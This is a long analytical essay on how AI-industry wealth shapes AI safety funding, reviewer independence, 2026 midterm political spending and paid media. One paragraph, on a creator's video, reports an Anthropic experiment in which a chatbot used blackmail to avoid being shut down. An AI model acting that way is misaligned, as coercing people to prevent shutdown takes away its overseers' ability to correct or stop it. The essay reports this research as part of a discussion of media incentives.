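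Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think that money doesn't hold him to his view. He once received a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, which he understood was partly meant to give him enough savings to change his mind. He has also changed MIRI's direction twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for a rapid advance towards powerful AI, that making such AI safe might be a serious problem. In the early 2020s he concluded that technical work would not be ready in time, and MIRI moved towards public warning. Both changes carried some risk of losing donors, but they are weak evidence about whether he could become less alarmed, because each made him more so.

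The Mechanize founder offered a similar defence. He had argued against AI risk in hundreds of posts and comments since at least 2023, and said he had no plan to start a company until shortly before he did. This is good evidence that the company didn't cause his opinions, and Yudkowsky's long record is similar evidence in his case. The simpler explanation is that both men chose work that fit views they already held. Money could still make it harder for them to abandon those views later, even if they first held them sincerely.

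The founder also thought that people overestimate the influence of money relative to that of friends and colleagues, noting that plenty of billionaires vote for higher taxes. One vote hardly changes a billionaire's tax bill, and one essay hardly changes the value of an AI company, so people lose little money by voting or writing against their financial interest. This is less true of people who make decisions inside companies or foundations, because their opinions do have financial consequences.

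The formula also suggests that junior nonprofit staff may have more at stake than the famous people in these arguments. A senior machine-learning researcher at METR could move to a company, but a policy analyst or event organiser with no offer from OpenAI may find that the next best job pays half as much. Nonprofit salaries that look modest in San Francisco are also high by the standards of almost anywhere else.

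### The fortunes behind the coming donations

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding from the prospectus. The seven founders hold about 1.70 billion shares, so the 80% they have promised to give away comes to 1.36 billion shares. Those are worth $113 billion at the offer price, close to the $112 billion usually reported. Each founder who kept the promise would still have shares worth about $4 billion.

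These sums depend heavily on the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed that week at $88.30. The fall cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $32 billion, 17 times what the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Other gifts would come from the company and its staff. In October, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it has committed 5% of its shares. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. With these additions, the fund would grow faster than the company. After the first, it would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times its original value.

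Anthropic also matches shares that employees donate, at three to one for long-serving staff and one to one for newer ones, according to *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch investigation. An early employee who gives away $1 million of shares can thus send $4 million to charity, which gives nonprofits a good reason to care what a few hundred early employees think of them. The company says about half its employees take part in donation matching (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*).

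Most of this money will arrive slowly. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on listing day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* says the founders must generally wait up to a year, though they can transfer as much as 29% of their shares from about May 2027.

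Under these rules, employees can't sell shares quickly before publishing something damaging, so they have little chance to profit from the timing of a warning. But someone who becomes worried about the company's conduct also can't quickly reduce their dependence on it, and may have to remain a large shareholder for months.

The OpenAI Foundation's fortune is of a similar size. Its 26% stake is usually valued at $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives that as OpenAI's valuation in October 2025. It also reports that OpenAI was preparing to list at up to $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth $260 billion. The $130 billion figure is probably out of date, but the foundation will not know how much it can raise until it sells.

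### Which promises bind

| Commitment | Approximate value | What holds the giver to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders: 80% of their shares | $113 billion | a voluntary promise that each founder can withdraw |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund: 5% of the company | $71 billion | the company has committed the shares, but it owns the fund |
| Anthropic's matching of staff donations | $46 billion | an obligation that takes effect when employees donate |
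| Employees' own pledges | $20 billion | mostly the employees' word until they transfer the shares |
| OpenAI Foundation: 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion or more | it already owns the shares, but chooses what to spend and on what |

The Anthropic values use the offer price of $83. TechCrunch used about $95, so its total for the fund, staff pledges and matching is $156 billion instead of $137 billion. With the founders' pledge, the Anthropic commitments come to about $250 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2.5 billion, more than its main funders expect to give this year. Some of the money will go to other causes. According to the US Treasury Secretary, one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

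Anthropic's firmest promise to outside charities is to match its employees' donations. It has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges that staff made before October 2026, and it has already matched some of them. Protos found that the company recorded a $2 billion expense for donations that employees made in August, then handed over about 28 million shares in October.

The Public Benefit Fund commitment is much looser. Anthropic made it subject to shareholders' approval and left the later 2% steps to the board's discretion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic said that none of the fund's shares would go to lobbying or politics. Anthropic had not yet announced how the fund would be governed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Until it does, a critic of Anthropic who wants money from the fund has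 to assume that Anthropic will decide who gets it.

Anthropic's founders could donate nearly all their wealth and still keep a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. Through a separate company, they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of those votes and no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" that can appoint and remove a majority of the board. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

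Anthropic's legal form does little to constrain the company. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance profit against the interests of others, but experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said it has wide leeway to decide how to measure the public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly.

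### When a reviewer's donors own the company

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reported that Karnofsky, who led the work on it, then pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. A reviewer might therefore own no Anthropic shares but still expect funding from employees who do.

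This could influence even an honest reviewer. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animals, told KSL that anyone who can get a future billionaire's phone number will be "knocking down their door". His own group has tried to be gentle and respectful. A reviewer who takes the same care might choose a milder word in a report, or publish a week later so that the company can respond.

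Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI analyse the Hugging Face breach, already has a simpler version of this problem because it relies heavily on Coefficient for funding. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, while Manifund reports more than $70 million over two years. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the $36 million is roughly half of the larger grant or an earlier grant, which would bring the total to more than $106 million. This makes little difference for judging Redwood's dependence, because Coefficient is paying about $35 million a year whether the figures describe one grant or the $36 million was a separate grant for one year.

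Moskovitz and Tuna moved their early stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals, into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. Any interest remaining from that investment would have encouraged Redwood to be hard on OpenAI. But OpenAI had chosen Redwood for the work, and a reviewer who wants to be invited again has a reason to be lenient. Nothing published so far shows that either pressure changed the analysis. A review of Anthropic by a group that hoped for donations from Anthropic's staff would be more worrying, because both pressures would favour leniency.

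Stan concludes more broadly that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is mostly a forecast, since most of Coefficient's money still comes from a fortune that began with Facebook. If it comes true, a crash in AI shares would cut the budgets of the people who check AI companies just when those companies were most tempted to save money on safety.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. Its wealth is overwhelmingly in OpenAI shares, it appoints OpenAI's board, and it is hiring someone to make grants for AI model safety. If one of its grantees found a fault that cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose at least $6.5 billion, many times what it has spent on safety so far. It might fund such work anyway, because finding faults is part of its mission, but a grantee would still have reason to ask whether such a finding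 would affect the renewal of its grant.

### Would these donors pay for a pause?

A pause in developing more powerful AI would probably lower the value of AI companies, which gives their shareholders a reason not to fund people who campaign for one. PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI are unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's shares, according to Transformer. Pause advocates already complain that funders turn them down.

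The promise to give the money away does not remove this motive. If a law lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $11 billion, roughly six times the AI safety field's expected funding for 2026. A founder who wanted the money only to cure diseases or make AI safe could sincerely regard that as a terrible loss. Because such a founder would want a high share price in order to do good, the bias may be especially hard to notice.

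The pressure could spread to people who never take Anthropic money. A grantmaker who advises ten clients, two of them at AI companies, may hesitate to recommend a pause group even to the other eight. Donors often treat charitable money as interchangeable, so if one client pays for a pause campaign, another may feel that their own gift freed up the money for it. Writers who hope to work for a charity with such donors may also put off writing an article in favour of a pause.

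The donors' history is evidence of their sincerity. Dario Amodei was writing publicly about how to choose charities in 2010, 11 years before Anthropic existed. Jared Kaplan, another founder, remembers that when the two were doctoral students they discussed which causes could do the most good. Several founders and staff had promised to give away a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes such pledges. People who simply wanted to keep their money are unlikely to have promised to give away 80% of it. The donors may also fund AI safety because they are afraid of AI, and their work gives them a better view of the danger than most other donors have.

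Selling shares also helps, because a former employee who has moved most of their holding into cash or an ordinary investment fund no longer loses much if Anthropic's share price falls. Anthropic's 5,300 employees disagree with one another, so an advocate of a pause would need to persuade only a few of the richer ones.

Jaan Tallinn's giving is the best evidence that someone with AI wealth can support restrictions on AI. His fortune may depend on the AI boom, as Chen suspects, yet Manifund lists among his priorities speed limits on AI, off-switches and committees with the power to veto development. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections between frontier AI companies. But Tallinn is an outside investor who was funding work on AI risk long before the boom. His example is a less reliable guide to how an Anthropic engineer will give, because the engineer's colleagues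 might take a donation to PauseAI as an insult.

Anthropic has described the danger more ambiguously since it decided to sell shares to the public. According to The Straits Times, its prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and about 80 of its 261 main pages cover risks. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the danger sound much more ordinary than the company believes it is. The page count is not very reassuring, because most prospectuses contain long lists of risks to protect the company from lawsuits if things go wrong. The tone is better evidence, and Mowshowitz's reading of it suggests that the company is playing the danger down.

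He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone and wants any limits to apply to the whole industry. A company that sincerely feared a race would want that, because rivals could overtake it if it stopped alone, but so would a company that mainly wanted to protect its share price. Its employees' donations will probably be hard to interpret for the same reason. Gifts to evaluators, technical research and campaigns for industry-wide rules would fit both motives, while a large gift to a group that wants Anthropic itself to stop would be hard to explain by self-interest. Most staff can't donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so this evidence isn't available yet.

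### How well the safeguards work

Coefficient has gone furthest in giving up its own gains. It sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for mosquito nets, rather than stay with Coefficient or Good Ventures. The purpose is to keep Coefficient from having a financial interest in companies that the AI policy it funds would affect. According to AMF, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

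AMF is a good choice of recipient because a charity that buys nets has little influence over AI policy and cannot return the favour. But Coefficient also cares about malaria, so it would still benefit indirectly if AMF's shares rose in value. If they went from $200 million to $400 million, for example, Coefficient could spend up to $200 million less of its own money on nets and use it for something else. The words "by default" also allow exceptions. On balance, the arrangement removes most of the temptation to favour a particular company but does less to reduce the general interest in AI shares doing well.

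Moskovitz and Tuna's gift of their Anthropic stake is harder to judge because the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received it. If that nonprofit works on AI, the conflict of interest has moved to the nonprofit, where outsiders can't see it. Naming the recipient would be easy and would largely settle whether a conflict remains. Other grantmakers face similar questions. Macroscopic, for instance, also invests for profit in the areas where it makes grants.

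Astralis refuses money from AI companies and their staff, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy, and it says that no single donor dominates. Even with this rule, it had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. As Manifund describes it, the rule does not mention former employees or investors who never worked for an AI company, though either could own far more AI stock than a junior employee whom the rule excludes. Astralis publishes no donation totals on its own site, so outsiders have to take its word that no donor dominates.

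Disclosure would be easier. A nonprofit could state what proportion of its income comes from people with a large stake in AI companies, so that readers could decide how much to trust its judgement of those companies. But the nonprofit may not know, because many Anthropic employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which let donors give shares now and recommend charities later, sometimes anonymously. Readers would also know to be cautious but not how cautious to be, and disclosure wouldn't correct a report that a researcher had already softened.

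Caps on money from one source limit the harm that a single angry donor can do. Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of $10 million takes no more than 20% of it, or $2 million, from AI company staff. It could survive losing all of that. But if the other $8 million comes from a grantmaker that raises half its money from the same people, $6 million, or 60% of the budget, depends on them despite the cap. A useful cap would have to trace money back to the original donor.

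Strict caps on Coefficient's share of each grantee's funding would make the field more independent but would also reduce its total funding. The other 12 funders in Manifund's table expect to give a total of $852 million in 2026. If those were the only other sources and no grantee could take more than half its money from Coefficient, Coefficient could place at most $852 million of its planned $1 billion. With a limit of one third, it could place at most $426 million, and much of the field would shrink.

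Longer grants may do more to protect people who disagree with their funders, and for less money. A reviewer with three years of guaranteed funding can publish an unwelcome finding in the first year and have two years to look for other support. Redwood's two-year grant and Epoch AI's three-year grant offer some of this protection, as long as the funder cannot stop payment over a disagreement. The gift of cryptocurrency to Yudkowsky followed the same reasoning. Such a gift reduces the money a person would lose by changing their mind, though it cannot make them change it.

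## Spending on politics and the media, by both sides

Some of the money made from AI pays for attempts to persuade voters, legislators and the public. Two networks of political groups led this spending in the 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Public First wants stricter safeguards and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adopting such safeguards. Each network has a super PAC for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

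### Money raised and money spent

Leading the Future had raised about $125.8 million by 29 October, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Nearly all of it came from five donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. OpenAI is not among these donors and says it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026).

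On the other side, the Public First network's central nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). The spending totals and election results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the count based on federal filings comes from CNBC, as summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

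| | For lighter rules: Leading the Future | For stricter rules: Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125.8 million | $80 million |
| Largest named donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, $100 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Money barred from election use | none known | at least $20 million, perhaps $40 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own count |
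| Spent for or against federal candidates by 20 October, from filings | about $34 million | about $39 million, for all groups seeking stricter rules |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48, of whom 41 won and two awaited results | 17, of whom 10 won |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, Anthropic said the July money was for public education and policy work and could not be used to help or oppose any candidate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the same condition without limiting it to the July money, so the condition may apply to all $40 million.

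Even then, Public First Action had $40 million from other donors that it could use on elections. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined filings showing that it passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. The records are therefore consistent with Anthropic's condition, but the condition doesn't separate the company from the election campaign very well, because if Anthropic pays for staff and educational advertising, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

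Public First's own figure of $63 million is larger than the $40 million of unrestricted money. The difference may include educational advertising, later donations or direct gifts to the super PACs, such as the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave.

Leading the Future's figures are also hard to reconcile. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the group had just over $20 million left at the end of the cycle. That implies it paid out about $105 million, nearly twice the $54 million in the table. Salaries, consultants and advertising that names no candidate could explain some of the gap, and the committees' post-election filings should show how much.

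Sources disagree on which side spent more. CNBC puts the groups for stricter rules ahead, by $39 million to $34 million. PaidForPolitics, a tracker cited in UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections*, puts them behind, with $25.6 million against $36 million. The counts probably include different groups. For example, an Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler, created a separate super PAC to support one candidate, and a count of Public First alone would exclude it. CNBC's figures are also inconsistent, as its four subtotals come to $73 million but its stated total is $78.5 million. The two sides appear to have spent similar amounts on candidates, although the side for lighter rules raised considerably more.

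Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, discloses less about its own donors than Leading the Future, the group on the opposing side. About half of Public First Action's money came from people or organisations whose names are not public. Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from publicly named donors, but the donors to its nonprofit, Build American AI, are not public.

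All of this is small compared with other spending in American politics. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. All independent groups together had spent $3.1 billion on congressional races by 24 October, so the AI groups' share was about 2.5%. Elon Musk alone put in more than $445 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals gave to super PACs and secretive nonprofits before the midterms. Lobbying is additional, and the report treats it as a further means of influence that remains available after the election.

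### What the election money bought

Very little of this money paid anyone to say that AI is dangerous or safe. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also backed candidates of both parties in Texas, with ads that suited each party's voters and didn't mention AI.

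The spending can affect what politicians say about AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and other legislators may have concluded that sponsoring such laws is risky. But Public First spent about $15 million to help him, so a legislator could also conclude that sponsoring one brings in money. Together, the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, 42% of their total spending on primaries.

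Candidates did not always agree with the networks that supported them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom it supported with nearly $600,000, took a position closer to its own and spoke of preserving American innovation, though he may have held that view before it supported him.

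The win rates in the table are also weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without it. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The largest such effort, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado. Both already favoured regulation before the group supported them, so its money seems to have helped them reach Congress rather than changed their views.

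Leading the Future can get much of what it wants without winning arguments. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network doesn't want a strong federal law, so it needs only enough friendly senators to block one, while its opponents need a large majority to pass it. But its supporters also want Congress to override state laws, which would require a majority too.

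### Donations by company staff

Employees of AI companies also give directly to candidates, who can spend the money on staff and rallies as well as advertising. Federal law limits each person to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a candidate's primary and general election. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000.

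About 70 donors at Anthropic gave an average of about $12,500 each. The three largest gave $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together nearly a third of the total. Bores received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000. Employees gave a further $119,000 to AnthroPAC, a committee the company set up in April. The donations came from a small and very committed group, and they don't show what most of the company's staff think.

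Donations to Bores from Anthropic's staff are weak evidence of independent conviction, because their chief executive was on the same side. Donations from OpenAI's staff are stronger evidence. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while their president was paying for the campaign against him. The donations were public, because election filings list donors by name and employer, and stricter rules might also reduce the value of the employees' shares.

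These employees probably cared about AI safety before they donated, since Transformer reported that many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work in related areas. Their donations show that a large financial stake in a company doesn't always keep people quiet, but we can't tell from them how many colleagues agreed and stayed silent.

Staff pressure also appears to have cost Leading the Future $25 million. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of that amount after OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign against Bores. The sum is more than 80 times what OpenAI's staff had given to candidates by March. A company that depends on a few hundred researchers has reason to listen to their complaints, because its rivals would gladly hire them. Office staff who are easier to replace may not have the same protection.

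### Paid journalism, videos and advertising

Funders also pay for public communication outside elections. The arrangements differ in how much control they give the payer.

| Channel | Who pays | Who chooses the speaker | Who controls the content | What the audience can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center fellowships and grants | Tarbell, from its donors | Tarbell, with the newsroom | the newsroom's editors | what the newsroom discloses |
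| Congressional fellowships | the programme's donors | the programme and the legislator's office | the legislator | varies by programme |
| Frame Fellowship for video creators | the programme | its organisers | the creator, within a quota | depends on the creator |
| ControlAI sponsorships | ControlAI | ControlAI | the creator, for a paying sponsor | that the video is sponsored |
| Future of Life Institute media projects | the institute | the institute, from applications | the creator, once the institute accepts the project | the institute's planned budget |
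| Build American AI advertising | unnamed donors | Build American AI | Build American AI | which stations sold the time, but not who paid the group |

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in newsrooms and gives grants for articles. Editors still decide what to print, so a donor can't order a frightening story. But a newsroom that can't afford an AI reporter may accept one whose salary comes from outside, and its readers will then see more about AI and less about other subjects. If the people who choose the reporters prefer applicants who worry about catastrophe, coverage could also become more alarming even if no one interferes with the articles.

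Transformer's report on staff donations names employees of Coefficient Giving among the people who gave to Bores and Wiener, and discloses in the same passage that Coefficient is Transformer's main donor. This is good disclosure because it lets readers allow for a friendly attitude to AI safety, but they still can't tell whether an independent outlet would have used the same headline, which called the donations a possible "secret weapon". AI companies have financial ties to newsrooms as well. A Washington Post article on safety groups and video creators, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, discloses that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

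In a congressional fellowship, an outside programme pays a specialist to work for a legislator. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, runs the best-known fellowship for AI policy. The legislator decides what to say and can ignore the fellow's advice. The donor has influence because it decides which kind of specialist a busy office can have for free.

Funding for video creators comes with more explicit conditions. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required 60% of a creator's output to concern AI's effects on society. Workplace automation counts as well as catastrophic risk, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly makes videos about jobs. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

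ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, pays established creators because its own channel has few viewers. The videos it posted there in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The sponsorship gave ControlAI access to SciShow's audience even though SciShow's Hank Green said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", while taking the opposing views seriously. Green has also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor.

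Audiences can reward exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, posted one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Someone who earns money or status from views has a reason to make that change whether or not a foundation funds them. People who make exciting claims about AI's benefits can be rewarded in the same way.

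Build American AI controls its message most tightly. Truthdig reported that it ordered at least $2.5 million of television advertising in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas between early September and late October. The Ohio ads credited data centres with $40 billion of investment and 95,000 jobs. They also said that "special interests" would not build the future, though Build American AI, which paid for them, is itself tied to the AI industry's largest super PAC. In less than two months the group spent over four times the Future of Life Institute's yearly budget for media projects. Its ads competed with local anger about data centres and had little to do with warnings of catastrophe.

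### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks accuses certain donors and organisations of manufacturing public distrust of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt has counted more than $1 billion in funding from them, which Sacks calls "propaganda money". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source, though the total also includes gifts from the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin.

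A total of $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI is plausible. Open Philanthropy's reported grants through 2025, including those under its new name, Coefficient, come to about $850 million, without counting other funders. But Weiss-Blatt's figure covers money to study or reduce the risk, and much of it did not pay for publicity. Most of Coefficient's 2025 money went to technical research, security and fieldbuilding. A grant for testing whether engineers can control an untrustworthy model may lead to a worrying paper, but calling the whole grant propaganda assumes that the research was never meant to find anything out.

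The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, uses a much larger figure of $5.9 billion. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion plus the $1.85 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026 comes to only $2.85 billion, or 48% of the group's figure, so at least $3 billion must be something other than AI safety grants. The group's total most likely includes the same donors' giving to other causes. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also fund scientific research, animal welfare and malaria nets, and spending on nets doesn't affect what Americans think about AI.

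Sacks's evidence that the spending changed opinion was a poll in which 83% of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in economic growth, press freedom and much else, so the gap doesn't show what effect American donations had. A better test would compare people who had seen the funded material with similar people who had not, or measure opinion before and after a campaign.

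View counts suggest that the funded videos had a small direct effect. ControlAI's two big collaborations had 3.4 million views together. Adding Spartz's 10 million and the 5.8 million for the trailer of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger, both of which donors may or may not have funded, brings the total to about 19 million. If every view came from a different American adult, the videos would have reached about 7% of American adults. The true share must be lower because some people watch more than once and many viewers live elsewhere.

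Public opinion also counts against Sacks. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. If donors had spent $1 billion frightening people about extinction and succeeded, extinction should rank higher. Seismic has a reason to publish this finding, since a low ranking means more work for marketing specialists. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same point to Roytburg, saying that people worry about cheating, bias and jobs.

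A weaker version of the accusation, that donors influenced the public by increasing the number of people who speak about existential risk, is harder to dismiss. For about ten years, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and officials to take the risk seriously. Journalists then had more experts to quote, and politicians had more advisers. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022, founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, and later appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders. Without philanthropy there would probably be fewer people like him, and the public might hear less about losing control of AI. Nobody has measured how much of today's distrust this influence explains.

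Voters' distrust of AI is real and widespread. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32% wanted them to continue. Industry spending has no better record of changing these opinions than safety groups' spending. Build American AI advertised heavily in Ohio, where 63% of people opposed AI data centres in a New York Times poll, and the senator who had supported data centres lost his seat. His opponent had spent $2.4 million on ads attacking him over them, so the result doesn't show what effect either side's advertising had.

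Sacks has a conflict of interest of his own, as a venture capitalist who has launched an AI super PAC.

### Company warnings as marketing or a bid for helpful rules

A second accusation is that leaders of AI companies, especially Anthropic, talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful, or that they want rules that would hurt competitors more than their own companies. Molly White's project Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. White told WYSU (2026) that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic.

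The claim that warnings about AI risk serve as marketing has some support. Anthropic tied its July gift to the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most advanced cybersecurity model at the time and first offered only to selected customers and governments. It warned that capable models in the wrong hands could threaten hospitals and power grids. To a bank that buys security software, such a warning also makes the product sound impressive. But an honest company with a dangerous model would say much the same thing, and Anthropic gave up sales for a while by limiting the release.

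Anthropic's share prospectus fits poorly with the theory that talk of extinction is marketing. On Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus played down the danger, whereas the company should have emphasized it if such talk attracted investors. This weakens the theory mainly as an account of how Anthropic raises money, because a company may still use alarming language with customers and calmer language with shareholders.

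Anthropic supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and measures to stop foreign groups from copying American models. Both would directly handicap Chinese rivals, so a company with no concern about catastrophe might ask for them too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for compulsory independent testing and for governments to have the power to stop the release of dangerous models, and these rules would bind Anthropic as well.

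Testing rules could still favour Anthropic. In an invented example, if the required tests cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.5% of it, while a competitor with revenue of $200 million would pay 25%. But rules that covered only the most capable models would spare most small companies and apply mainly to OpenAI, Google and others that can easily afford the tests. Anthropic's remaining advantage would be that it already does many of them. Whether a proposal protects incumbents therefore depends on details such as the threshold at which it applies.

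OpenAI's behaviour fits poorly with the theory that leading AI companies generally gain from regulation. Its president and some of its largest investors funded the campaign against stricter rules, although OpenAI can afford to comply with such rules at least as easily as Anthropic can. The theory could still hold for Anthropic if it gains more from regulation by selling itself as the safe choice, but it would then explain one company's strategy rather than the industry's warnings as a whole.

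So far, the political spending seems to have achieved little. By June, AI companies had spent money on 35 elections and were "getting very little in return", according to Fortune (2026), and the candidate Public First had spent the most on had just lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First did better in November, but the seats it helped win have not yet led to a federal law.

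Opponents of the AI companies have also used the companies' warnings against them. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much people hated systems that, by the companies' own account, would automate jobs and "maybe kill us all". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, mocked technology leaders for building bunkers while warning of extinction. If the warnings were meant to make the public like AI companies, they have failed. They may have been more effective at recruiting engineers, since people who fear AI often want to work for a company that shares the fear.

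Anthropic says that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself, and that it gave $40 million because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation. The gift is a poor test of sincerity, because the company could afford it whether it was acting on principle or for profit. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so rules that raised its value by 1% would add $15 billion, 375 times what it gave.

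Andreessen once called people who expected to profit from AI regulation "Bootleggers". He, Horowitz and their firm have since put $100 million into a campaign for lighter rules that would probably help the AI companies in which the firm invests. He may sincerely believe that those rules are best for the country, but by his own standard, the financial interest would still be a reason to check his arguments carefully.

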